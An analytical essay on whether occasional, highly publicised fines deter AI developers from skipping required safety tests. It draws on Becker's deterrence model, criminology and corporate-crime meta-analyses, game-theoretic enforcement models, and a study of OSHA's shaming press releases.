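# Whether Sparse, Exemplary Enforcement Deters Misconduct by AI Developers

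## What it means to deter by making an example

Deterrence means preventing misconduct by threatening punishment. A regulator with a small staff cannot pursue every firm that breaks its rules, so it may publicly punish one or two violators to deter other firms, a practice called exemplary enforcement. This approach is cheap, and a new agency can often afford nothing else. It is less clear whether it deters companies that build AI models.

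Suppose an agency has enough lawyers and engineers to bring one case a year, and the companies it oversees release a new model every few weeks. The agency proves that one developer skipped legally required safety tests, wins a fine and announces it. During the case, the other developers released at least a dozen models. Does the fine change what they do before releasing their next model?

Criminologists distinguish two effects that such a fine might have. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, uses "general deterrence" for the discouraging effect of the threat of punishment and "specific deterrence" for the effect of undergoing it. The economists Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, apply the distinction to regulated plants. In their study, specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement against a plant on that plant's later compliance, and general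 deterrence is the effect of enforcement against other plants. If an agency brings one case a year, specific deterrence can reach only one developer, so the rest of the industry changes only if general deterrence works.

### Becker's condition

Most economic writing on enforcement starts from one model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the model reduces to a short inequality. Let p be the chance that the agency catches and sanctions a violation, F the total cost of the sanction to the firm, and G the firm's gain from violating. The firm complies when

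p × F > G

The expected penalty is p × F. F includes more than the fine itself, since a sanctioned firm also pays lawyers, loses some customers and may have to postpone a product. G likewise includes more than direct savings. A developer that skips a month of testing saves the cost of the tests, but it may gain more from releasing its product a month earlier.

Suppose that developers commit twenty violations a year, that each is worth $10 million to the violator, and that the agency can bring one case a year. Then p is 5%, and the sanction has to cost the firm $200 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain. That is twenty times the gain, and this factor, 1/p, is the penalty multiplier. If the agency could bring five cases a year, the sanction would need to be only $40 million per case. If developers committed forty violations a year and the agency still brought one case, the sanction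 would need to be $400 million.

Becker saw that a government could save money by halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment. A risk-neutral offender would face the same expected penalty, but the state would spend less on investigators and courts. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies a probability close to zero and an enormous punishment, which is the purest theoretical case for exemplary enforcement. The argument is stronger for fines, because a fine moves money from one party to another while a prison term leaves everyone worse off. Becker also quotes Jeremy Bentham's older rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be", and points out that the rule is right only if something outside the regulator's control has already fixed one of the two quantities. This is true of an understaffed agency, whose budget fixes p and leaves it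 only F to adjust.

Legislatures usually cap F, including in AI laws. With a cap of $50 million, and leaving aside costs other than the fine, the highest expected penalty in the example is $2.5 million, a quarter of the gain. Some firms also cannot pay the full fine. A young company with $30 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the other $170 million of the theoretically correct $200 million penalty adds no deterrence.

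Becker allowed that judges or juries may also be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, so raising F can lower p or make each conviction more expensive. He noted that eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser offences, but courts seldom carried it out. Heavy sanctions also use up resources that could make punishment more certain. Hahn (2025), in *Swift and Certain Punishment*, points out that longer prison sentences leave fewer cells for other offenders. Regulators have limited staff time, and a company facing a $200 million penalty will presumably fight longer than one facing $2 million. Another objection is fairness, since in the example nineteen violators pay nothing and the twentieth pays $200 million. Hahn borrows the phrase "random draconianism" from the policy scholar Mark Kleiman for harsh punishment of whoever happens to get caught. Becker conceded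 that a society which counts this inequality as a harm may do better with more certainty, even where offenders dislike risk.

The last difficulty is that managers act on what they believe Becker's p to be, which may differ from its true value. The research firm NSI (2024) reviewed work on perceived risk and reports that people's estimates of their risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. A manager who thinks the 5% chance is 1% would calculate an expected penalty of $2 million instead of the true $10 million.

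Managers can also overestimate the chance of enforcement, and this is the best argument for making an example of one firm. A manager who read about a competitor's fine last week may put the chance at 20%, which gives the agency the deterrent effect of four cases when it has brought only one. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, suggest that well-publicised enforcement actions may matter more for how certain enforcement seems to other firms than for their effect on the defendant. That is plausible, but a manager who knows that the agency can bring only one case a year, and has just brought it against another firm, could conclude that the next eleven months are fairly safe. Game theorists have described ways for an agency to avoid this problem by concentrating its threat on one firm at a time, but these require more than publicity.

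### Certainty, severity and speed

Since Bentham and the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, writers on deterrence have described punishment by its certainty, severity and speed. Certainty is the probability that a sanction follows the offence, severity is how much the sanction hurts, and speed (or "celerity") is how soon it follows the offence. Exemplary enforcement gives up certainty and relies on severity, and research on crime gives reason to doubt that this works.

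Nagin reviewed five studies of imprisonment that he considered convincing. Three found that the threat of longer or more likely imprisonment had no detectable deterrent effect. One of these compared offending in Florida just before and just after people turned eighteen, when the penalties for most crimes rise sharply, and found almost no drop. A fourth, on California's "three strikes" law, found arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious conviction, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. The fifth was the only one to find a substantial effect. It was a randomised trial in which courts threatened people with a short jail term for unpaid fines, and the threatened jail term was both close and nearly certain. Nagin concluded that each addition to an already long sentence deters less than the one before.

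Policing studies had different results. When police doubled their patrols at high-crime spots in Minneapolis, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a survey of the economics literature, also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Certainty depends on the chances that someone discovers the offence, that the authorities then prosecute, that they win, and that a sanction follows. If the first is 25%, the second 40% and the third 50%, and every win brings a sanction, the overall chance is the 5% in the example. Almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the first of these, the chance of apprehension. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels",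 whose presence prevents offences, and much less by solving crimes afterwards. He suggests that apprehension deters because an arrest can damage a person's reputation and standing whatever sentence follows, and this harm may exceed that of the formal sanction.

Curl and Rozenshtein rely on the principle of certainty from Nagin's 2013 review when they argue that monitoring AI developers may be worth more than higher statutory penalties. Applying findings about burglars to AI developers is a large extrapolation, and one case Nagin mentions should make a regulator cautious. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud changed less. Skipping a safety test resembles fraud more than robbery because it happens inside a company, where no patrol would see it. A regulator's equivalent of a visible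 police officer is someone with access to the test records.

Researchers have studied the speed of punishment least. Nagin observes that even in theory its effect is ambiguous for many punishments, because some people would rather get a prison term over with. Delaying a fine, however, always favours the payer. If the $200 million penalty above arrives after four years of litigation, it is worth about $114 million at the time of the violation to a company that discounts future costs at 15% a year. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is then $5.7 million, well short of the $10 million gain. The agency would have to win about $350 million to make up for the delay.

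### What researchers know about firms

Companies might respond to severity more than burglars do, because they employ people to calculate risk and usually expect to still be in business when a fine is imposed. But the evidence is limited. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) identified 265 eligible studies of how law, sanctions and regulation affect corporate offending. It calculated 25 average effects for different combinations of intervention and unit of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, and four of the 25 were statistically significant.

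For punitive sanctions, the category closest to exemplary enforcement, they found no consistent deterrent effect on individuals or companies. Results for inspections and other regulatory policies were contradictory at company level. Eight studies that compared groups of firms showed a sizeable deterrent effect on average, while in eighteen correlational studies more regulation went with slightly more offending. Combinations of several interventions had a small but significant deterrent effect on both individuals and companies. The average correlation for companies was 0.11, so differences in treatment accounted for a little over 1% of the variation in offending.

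Even these figures may overstate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects in older studies and in studies without control variables, which often means that something other than the intervention contributed to the effect. They called their findings inconclusive. The mix of offences also makes the findings harder to apply to AI. In their breakdown by offence, 48% of the effect sizes came from environmental violations, 30% from financial violations, and 0.6% from consumer safety violations, perhaps the closest category to an unsafe AI product.

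*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis by members of the same team, covered 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single type of intervention with a significant deterrent effect, and punitive sanctions alone again had none. This is weak support for inspection over punishment. It agrees with the research on policing, but it draws on much the same literature as the earlier analysis, with much the same faults.

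Earnhart and Friesen studied 508 large chemical plants in the United States from 1995 to 2001 and measured how much each discharged relative to its permit. Where enforcement was already strong, making it more certain or more severe reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. But an increase in either was followed by more pollution where enforcement was weak. Their explanation is that some managers comply because they want to obey the law, and that a small threat can crowd out this motive without being large enough to replace it. Other explanations are possible, since the study did not observe the managers' motives. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that an agency bringing one modest case a year could slightly increase misconduct.

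### Four ways for an agency to work

An agency's overall way of working is its enforcement posture. Exemplary cases are one posture, and the alternatives change different parts of Becker's inequality.

A warning letter formally alleges a violation and asks for correction, but does not yet impose a penalty. An agency can send letters to many firms for the price of one lawsuit. This raises a firm's chance of hearing from the agency, but F stays near zero unless the recipient believes that a lawsuit will follow. Simpson and colleagues grouped warning letters with other "non-punitive actions" and reported no separate average effect for them.

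Routine supervision consists of regular information demands, inspections or audits. It most resembles Nagin's sentinels because it raises the chance of discovering misconduct before anyone complains. It is also the hardest approach for an understaffed agency to sustain, since inspectors need salaries every year and enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad test.

Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make without being legally required to. No agency has set p or F for them. A company that keeps such a promise against its own interest is probably acting out of conviction, concern for what its staff and customers think, or fear of a stricter law. Someone still has to notice if the company breaks the promise.

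Most agencies combine exemplary cases with routine supervision. A letter is more frightening when last year's letters led to lawsuits, and an inspection can supply the evidence for an exemplary case. This makes the two approaches harder to compare, because the effect of a fine may depend on the supervision behind it.

### Practice and paperwork

Changes to developers' published policies would not by themselves show that a case had worked. Other developers might respond to the fine by publishing longer reports with their next models and revising their safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities each developer tests for and the safeguards each capability triggers. An observer counting documents would see a large effect, even if the models were exactly as they would have been without the fine.

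A change in practice is a change in what happens to a model. For example, the developer runs a test it would otherwise have skipped, holds back a release until it has fixed what the test found, or adds a safeguard such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. These steps take time, use computing power or reduce sales, and looking for those effects is a useful way to check whether anything has changed. Changed paperwork means new policies, disclosures, job titles and committees. A new safety framework is paperwork until a test result crosses one of its thresholds and the developer delays the launch.

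Becker's condition gives a reason to expect firms to attend to paperwork first. Curl and Rozenshtein note that an outsider can easily verify whether a company submitted a model for review before release, but not whether its internal safety practices match its public commitments. Suppose the chance of discovery and sanction is 50% for a missing document and 5% for a skipped test, and that either would cost the firm $20 million. The expected penalty is $10 million for the missing document and $1 million for the skipped test, so a sensible manager writes the document first. The fine then mainly deters the violation that is easiest to see. Simpson and colleagues mention a related habit among regulated firms, "creative" compliance.

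Researchers on water pollution can compare a plant's monthly discharge with its permit, but no single number allows a similar comparison for an AI model. Timing can also mislead, because a developer that adds a safeguard a month after a competitor's fine may have planned it for a year. Better evidence would be a change that occurred at firms under the agency's jurisdiction but not at similar firms outside it, or internal records showing that managers discussed the case before deciding to make the change.

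Paperwork still has some use in enforcement. Once a developer publicly states that it ran a particular test, an investigator can ask for the results, and a former employee can say there were none. Where the law punishes false statements, the agency may find the lie easier to prove than the harm the missing test would have caught.

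## Models in which punishing one firm restrains many

In the example of an agency that brings one case a year, each of the twenty violators had a 5% chance of punishment. If only two developers had broken the rules, the chance would have been 50% on the same budget. A firm's risk therefore depends on how many other firms are violating. This is the starting point of the strongest theoretical case for sparse enforcement, which is that an agency able to punish only one firm may be able to restrain them all if most already comply.

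Mark Kleiman and the policy researcher Beau Kilmer made this case in a 2009 article, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. The blog Computational Legal Studies (2009) reprinted the abstract. Kleiman later explained the logic for general readers in *Positive Feedback and Strategic Enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. His game has two players, but it extends to any number.

### Five firms and one punishment

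Suppose five developers each gain 1 by skipping a required safety test. A sanction costs a developer 3, and the agency can sanction one developer per round. It sees every violation and picks among the violators at random. If all five skip the test, each has a one-in-five chance of losing 3, an expected loss of 0.6. That is less than the gain of 1, so all five keep skipping. If nobody skips the test, a lone violator would lose 3 for certain, so nobody starts. Both situations are equilibria, meaning that no firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so the same firms under the same law can settle into either.

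Two violators would each expect to lose 1.5, three would each expect to lose exactly 1, and four would each expect to lose 0.75. Violating is therefore worthwhile only for a developer that expects at least three others to violate. Kleiman compares the two situations to an orderly classroom, where a teacher can give her full attention to one child who throws a spitball, and an unruly one, where she is too busy breaking up a fight to notice the spitball.

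An agency that finds all five developers violating could stop them by increasing its capacity to punish. If it could sanction two per round, each violator would expect to lose 1.2, and all five would comply. The agency would then have nobody to punish and could return to its old budget. Kleiman stresses that a greater capacity to punish can lead to less punishment, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect.

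The agency can get the same result without more money by announcing an order of priority. It ranks the developers from A to E and promises to sanction the highest-ranked violator. A now loses 3 if it violates, whatever the others do, so A complies. B can foresee this and knows that it would be the highest-ranked violator, so B complies too. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E, so nobody violates and the agency doesn't have to sanction anyone.

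An ordinary exemplary fine lacks this ranking. If the agency fines one of the five and the others expect next year's choice to be random again, each still expects to lose 0.6. If they think the agency won't pick the same firm twice in a row, the other four expect to lose 0.75, which is still too little to deter them, and the firm just fined expects to lose nothing. In Kleiman's game, deterrence comes from announcing who is next, which a press release about last year's offender does not do.

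Real managers may not reason through five steps. Kleiman and Kilmer also ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer plays out many rounds with random variation. *Crime - Punishment Simulator* (samil, 2026) quotes the rules of one simulation from Kleiman's book on the subject. A probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. The probationers learn only from experience. Each starts with his own probability of violating, which rises whenever he gets away with a violation and falls whenever the officer sanctions him.

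Kleiman and Kilmer compared random punishment with "dynamic concentration", in which the agency focuses on a few offenders until they comply and then uses the freed capacity to take on more. Concentration reduced the punishment needed to tip a group from high to low offending, especially when warnings came first. A possible reason appears in the five-firm game, where the agency sanctions A until A stops, then B, then C, while keeping up the threat against those that have stopped. D and E would then each expect to lose 1.5 even if the agency chose its target at random, so they have reason to stop without being sanctioned. If A, B and C believe a warning, the agency can skip the first three sanctions as well.

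### Warnings as protection against mistakes

The economists Nyborg and Telle (2003) showed in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* that warnings can also prevent an agency from losing control by accident, even though they seem to encourage firms to wait for a warning before complying. They drew on the practice of Norway's pollution authority, which almost always sent violators a warning letter before considering prosecution. In most cases the letter seemed to be enough.

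In their example, a thousand firms must each spend $20,000 to comply. The agency has $100,000 for prosecutions, and every dollar it spends produces $2 in penalties, so it can impose $200,000 in total. Ten violators would each pay $20,000, but with eleven or more, violating is cheaper than complying. All the firms intend to comply, but each has a 0.8% chance of violating by mistake in any period. On average, eight firms violate per period, but there is an 18% chance that more than ten do. When that happens, managers who expect the next penalty to match the last one begin to violate on purpose. The agency has less than a 5% chance of getting through fifteen periods without this happening.

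If the agency warns first, a firm faces prosecution only after two mistakes in a row, which has a 0.0064% chance of happening, and the risk of losing control practically disappears. Restoring full compliance costs far more than maintaining it. In the version without mistakes, an agency can maintain it with a budget of just over $10,000 but would need more than $10 million to restore it when facing a thousand violators.

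### Why offending falls after a conviction and then returns

Firms in these models know how the agency will behave, but in practice they often have to infer its behavior from the last case. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman used the term "residual deterrence" for a fall in offending that outlasts the enforcement that caused it. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) presents a model to explain this effect. It cites bread manufacturers that reduced their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, and companies that reported their finances less aggressively after the US securities regulator acted against others in their industry.

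In one model, a regulator meets a new firm each period. The firm wants to break the law only if the regulator is not inspecting, and the regulator wants to inspect only if it is likely to catch someone. Firms see convictions but not inspections. Starting to inspect after a pause costs extra because the regulator has to hire specialists and learn about the industry. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission began pursuing large companies over privacy in the late 2000s, it needed a new forensics laboratory and more experts.

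Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the regulator, an inspection costs 1, and restarting inspections after a pause costs another 4. In a single round, an idle regulator will inspect only if the chance of an offence is at least 50%, because inspecting would cost it 5 in total. A regulator that is already inspecting needs a chance of only 10%. Other firms learn from a conviction that the regulator was inspecting. They infer that it probably still is, because a regulator that stops must pay the 4 again to restart, and so they offend less.

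Each period without a conviction then weakens this belief. If firms put the chance of inspection at 60% and one firm in five would offend, one period without a conviction lowers their estimate to about 55%, because an active regulator might have caught someone. Eventually the estimate and the rate of offending return to their old levels, until the next conviction. Higher start-up costs make the good behaviour last longer, but they also raise the rate of offending at other times. Dilmé and Garrett find that lower start-up costs reduce offending overall when inspections are frequent. A long quiet spell after a fine can therefore be a sign that the regulator is slow to start inspections.

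A rival explanation is that people give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett discuss a study of British executions for desertion in the First World War. The executions appear to have slightly reduced desertion by English soldiers, even though there was no sign that a recent execution made another more likely. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, the risk to other firms really is higher after a conviction, because the inspectors may still be at work. An agency that has spent its year's budget on one case cannot rely on this higher risk to deter other firms.

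### Concentrating inspections

An agency can also concentrate its inspections. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false deduction and who face a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax authority has enough staff to audit 6% of returns, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, the audit rate for that group doubles to 12%, the expected penalty rises to $120, and the group stops cheating. Everyone else would have cheated anyway, so the authority loses no deterrence by ignoring them.

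Concentration could also help the agency whose fines the law caps at $50 million. If it spreads its inspectors over twenty developers and catches 5% of violations, it deters nobody. If it inspects only four developers, it catches 25% of their violations, and the expected penalty of $12.5 million exceeds the $10 million gain and deters all four. Lando and Shavell prove that an agency with resources below a certain level should concentrate them all on one group. With more resources, it should enforce everywhere, though often at two different intensities.

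This result requires that the firms under scrutiny know they are being watched and cannot move their violations elsewhere, the way drivers can switch to an unpatrolled road. The advantage of concentrating enforcement on one group also disappears if the state can add inspectors at a constant cost, because whatever justifies intensive enforcement in that group then justifies it in all of them.

Enforcement can also be concentrated in time. Police sometimes run crackdowns, which are short periods of intense surveillance. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that randomly timed crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police with various aims, and traffic data from the Belgian police supported the theory. An earlier version of the paper defined crackdowns as announced in advance. The announcement matters here, as in the tax example, because drivers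 who did not know which days carried a 12% risk would assume the average of 6% every day and keep speeding.

An announcement also helps anyone who can hide misconduct until the crackdown ends. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) reports that when monitoring is costly and people can conceal what they do, random audits work better than predictable ones. An agency could announce a month of intensive checks without saying which records it will ask for. Still, a developer may be able to postpone a release for a month, unlike a driver who has to travel that day.

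When the law caps fines, an agency can use a firm's record to decide how closely to watch it. Harrington modeled this approach in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain a puzzle in American pollution control. According to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In Harrington's model, firms move between two groups according to what inspectors find. One group faces more frequent inspections and heavier fines, and a firm can leave it by complying.

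Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million a year and the maximum fine is $18 million. The agency inspects ordinary firms once every four years on average, and moves violators to a watch list without fining them. It inspects firms on the list once every two years on average, fines violators, and releases firms that pass. A developer that always violates while on the list expects to pay $9 million a year. One that complies until it passes an inspection spends about $20 million over two years, then violates off the list for about four years without being fined, so its average cost is $3.3 million a year. The developer therefore complies whenever it is on the list, which is about a third of the time. If the agency spread the same inspections evenly and fined every violator it found, the expected fine would be $6 million a year and the developer would never comply.

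This arrangement suits an industry in which the same few companies deal with the same agency for years, but it depends on the agency choosing the numbers well. Raymond (1999) reconsiders Harrington's model and points out that it assumes identical firms with known compliance costs, and that its results may not hold without those assumptions. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory test of the two-group scheme in which participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman explain the puzzle differently, proposing that the agency tolerates some violations in return for compliance elsewhere.

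### Scarce punishment and scarce detection

In the five-firm game, the agency sees every violation. If it detected only one in four, a lone violator would expect to lose 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1, so A would violate despite being first on the list, and so would the other four. No ranking can prevent this, because the agency lacks evidence of most violations. Ranking works only if the detection probability is higher than the gain divided by the penalty, which here is one third. When the agency detects only one in four, it has to find more violations or raise the penalty above 4, as Becker's condition requires.

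Ranked threats help an agency that has limited capacity to punish, but they don't solve the problem of limited capacity to detect violations. When firms comply, prosecutors have no cases to bring against them and can turn to other firms. Inspectors must keep checking, because an honest firm takes as long to check as a dishonest one. Lando and Shavell's tax authority therefore cannot move on from A–M to N–Z once the first group complies. Watching known violators more closely helps an agency use its inspectors better, but an inspector still has to catch each violator the first time.

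Kleiman accepted this limit. *Reducing Crime by Shrinking the Prison Headcount*, which he wrote with Kelsey Hollander, notes that most serious crimes never lead to an arrest and recommends the approach mainly for people on probation or parole, whom officers can watch more closely and sanction with less procedure. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which applied it to probationers, cost about $1,000 more per offender per year than ordinary probation and reduced felony arrests by almost two-thirds. The closest equivalent among AI companies would be a developer already under an order that opens its test records to the agency.

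Nyborg and Telle make an even stronger assumption, that the agency inspects every firm in every period and never misses a violation. They acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem. They also have in mind procedural duties, such as internal audits and staff training, which inspectors can check more easily than emissions. By the same reasoning, a ranked threat could plausibly make all five developers publish a safety framework without making them run the tests described in it.

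### Belief, follow-through and time

Even if the agency sees everything, A will comply only if it thinks the chance that the agency will carry out its threat is above one third. B must also expect A to believe the threat. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) warns that offenders may not notice even a large change in their risk, and recommends telling them directly and personally. *Focused Deterrence Strategies Effects on Crime*, a review of programmes that do this, quotes an older description of the deterrent threat as "a form of advertising". Communicating a threat should be easier with frontier developers than with street offenders, because there are few developers and they employ lawyers who read letters from regulators.

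One firm that the sanction cannot deter can leave other firms undeterred too. Suppose C gains 4 by skipping the test. It violates even though it is certain to lose 3, and it uses up the agency's only sanction in every round. D and E, which are below C on the list, can then violate without being punished. If the agency moved C to the bottom, only C would violate, but the agency would have to know that C has the most to gain.

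The threat also commits the agency to pursuing A even when B's violation did more harm or would be easier to prove. Dilmé and Garrett doubt that announcements alone can create such a commitment, because the officials who carry out a policy have their own motives. Officials who want convictions may prefer the easier case. If officials care only about deterrence, the model also allows an outcome in which they never inspect, because they expect other firms to ignore a conviction.

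Heavier fines do not necessarily reduce offending. In an earlier version of their model, Dilmé and Garrett (2015) found that a permanent increase in the penalty could raise offending in the long run. The regulator responded by inspecting less, so there were fewer convictions and fewer of the spells of good behaviour that follow them. They caution that this result depends on details of the model. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the same game-theoretic prediction, that inspectors will inspect less when penalties rise, but argue that punishment still deters because people do not reason that strategically.

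Both models also assume that firms can comply quickly. Firms in the game can comply as soon as they hear the threat, and those in Nyborg and Telle's model can correct a violation before the period ends. A developer that has fixed its release date and reserved no staff for testing cannot do either quickly. It could run a missed test after the release, but if it has already published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Some firms may also redesign the product so that the rule no longer covers it.

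### Choosing whom to punish

A ranked list can be criticized as unfair for the same reason as an ordinary exemplary fine, because if the agency fines only A, four equally guilty rivals keep their gains. Kleiman acknowledged that people care about how much crime there is, but also about whether a punishment is proportionate and whether a victim sees the wrong publicly acknowledged.

One reply is that a ranking punishes nobody if it works. Firm A is first in line for a sanction, but it knows this before deciding whether to comply, and it can avoid the sanction by obeying the law. This is fairer than a surprise fine on one violator out of twenty. The reply is weaker for Lando and Shavell's scheme, where the agency leaves part of the industry alone indefinitely, so the developers it watches would pay for tests while their competitors released untested models.

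The order can also follow a principle. The law professors Lemos and Stein (2010) propose that an agency concentrate on the worst violations. As violators cut back to avoid being among the worst, less serious violations become the worst remaining, so violators cut back further. If five developers have skipped one, two, three, four and five required tests, the last is most at risk of enforcement. Once it runs two of the missing tests, the developer that skipped four is most at risk. Few would object to this order, though the agency must be able to count the missing tests. Harrington's watch list has a similar justification, since a firm's own conduct puts it on the list.

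An efficient enforcement policy can still be unfair. The economists Garvie and Keeler found that a pollution regulator with limited resources would in most circumstances focus more of them on firms with higher abatement costs, and these firms would therefore face higher penalties. If safety testing costs a small developer more relative to its revenue, a similar policy could penalise small companies most. Letting officials choose in private the order in which firms are targeted also invites political use. If developers believe that one company is first because its executives criticised the government, the others may decide that staying on good terms with officials protects them better than running the tests.

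## Press releases about unsafe US workplaces

These models all assume that managers notice what an agency does to other firms and change their own conduct in response. The best evidence for this comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that received unusually large penalties. Johnson (2020) estimated in *Regulation by Shaming* that one release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

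### The $40,000 rule

OSHA oversees far more workplaces than it can inspect. In 2016, it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million they regulate. Its penalties are small, averaging about $4,600 per inspection in the years Johnson studied. David Michaels, who led the agency from 2009 to 2017, said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that he wanted to tackle the problem "wholesale rather than retail".

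OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. An earlier draft of the study, Johnson (2017), describes a typical case. In April 2009 an inspector issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, for hazards such as missing guardrails. In its release, OSHA suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

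Before May 2009, each regional office made its own rules for press releases, and some issued almost none. That month, headquarters told seven of the ten regions to issue one for any penalty of at least $40,000, and set the cutoff at $45,000 in the other three. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that high.

The cutoff created a natural experiment. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but under the rule only the first gets a press release. If workplaces near the first plant improve more than workplaces near the second, the release is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Because both plants receive nearly the same penalty, the comparison measures the effect of adding publicity to a fine, but not the effect of the fine itself.

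The design would fail if managers could bargain their penalties down to $39,000, or if inspectors raised penalties to shame firms they disliked. However, OSHA never announced the cutoff, and officials told Johnson that inspectors calculate penalties by a fixed method. He found no cluster of penalties just above or just below the cutoff. Workplaces on either side of it had similar records of past violations and were about equally likely to have a union.

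### The effect on other workplaces

Johnson looked at inspections of other workplaces in the same sector during the three years after each penalty. Johnson reports in the published tables that inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 5 km if the original penalty was above the cutoff. This figure understates the effect of publicity because regional offices followed the rule loosely, and a penalty above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If those additional releases produced the whole improvement, each one must have had about four times the effect, or 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the average of 2.29 without a release.

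That percentage is the study's best-known result, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the average workplace had to begin with. The estimates for larger areas are smaller and draw on many more inspections. A release reduced violations by 0.84 within 10 km, 0.81 within 25 km and 0.66 within 50 km. The last figure, a 30% fall, is probably the safer one to remember. In the 2017 draft, Johnson found no effect at any distance on workplaces in other sectors.

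The improvement showed no clear sign of fading over the three years. The violations that inspectors considered most likely to cause serious harm fell by at least as large a percentage as violations overall, so employers did more than correct trivial faults.

Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, which could distort these results. If a press release prevents accidents at the worst workplaces, inspectors visit fewer of them and the sample changes. To address this, Johnson repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at neighbouring workplaces fell by about 43%, compared with 45% for all inspections, though the estimate for planned inspections is less certain (p = 0.07).

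Injuries are a better test of whether employers changed their practices, since paperwork cannot prevent them. Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA opened after a worker died or at least three were hospitalized. In the 2017 draft, a penalty just above the cutoff led to 0.13 fewer of these inspections within 5 km over three years, a drop equal to 47% of the average. Such accidents are rare, so the result is based on few events and is barely statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the fall in violations.

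### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 50 km, and finds about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194. The published figure of 210 presumably reflects less rounded inputs.

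The uncertainty in the 30% matters more than the rounding. Its confidence interval runs from about 8% to 52%, so one release could have the same effect as 50 to 340 inspections. The calculation also counts only the improvement at the inspected workplace. If nearby employers also improve when they hear about an inspection, a release is equivalent to fewer inspections than calculated.

Even the low end is a large effect for a page of text. But OSHA could not have replaced 210 inspections with one more release, because every release reported what an inspector had found, and fewer inspections would have meant fewer large penalties to publicise.

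### Why managers responded

Managers may have feared that OSHA would inspect them next, or they may have feared the publicity itself. Johnson favours the second explanation, partly because publicised workplaces also improved. They had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces just under the cutoff, even though both groups already knew from experience that OSHA inspects and fines. However, this comparison covers only 468 inspections, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents are excluded.

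His other test was whether neighbouring workplaces mainly corrected the violations described in the release, as they might if they were guessing what inspectors would look for. Publicised violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Johnson takes this as evidence against fear of inspection as the explanation. The evidence is weak, because the publicised violations were less common to start with, so the same drop was a 25% reduction for them and 15% for the others.

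The comparison between areas with strong and weak unions is more persuasive. In counties where unions were common, a release reduced violations within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection, but it had no effect in other counties. Similarly, the reduction was 1.69 in states without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay union dues, and there was no reduction in states with these laws. According to the 2017 draft, workplaces in strongly unionised areas improved whether or not they had a union themselves.

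Johnson concludes that employers feared their workers' response. Workers who learn that a job is dangerous may leave, demand higher pay or organise, all of which they can do more effectively where unions are strong. But employers may also have feared inspections. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2023 that about 30% of OSHA inspections begin with a worker's complaint, and unionised workers may find it easier to complain. Right-to-work states also tend to have other laws that favour employers, so comparing them with other states does not isolate the effect of unions.

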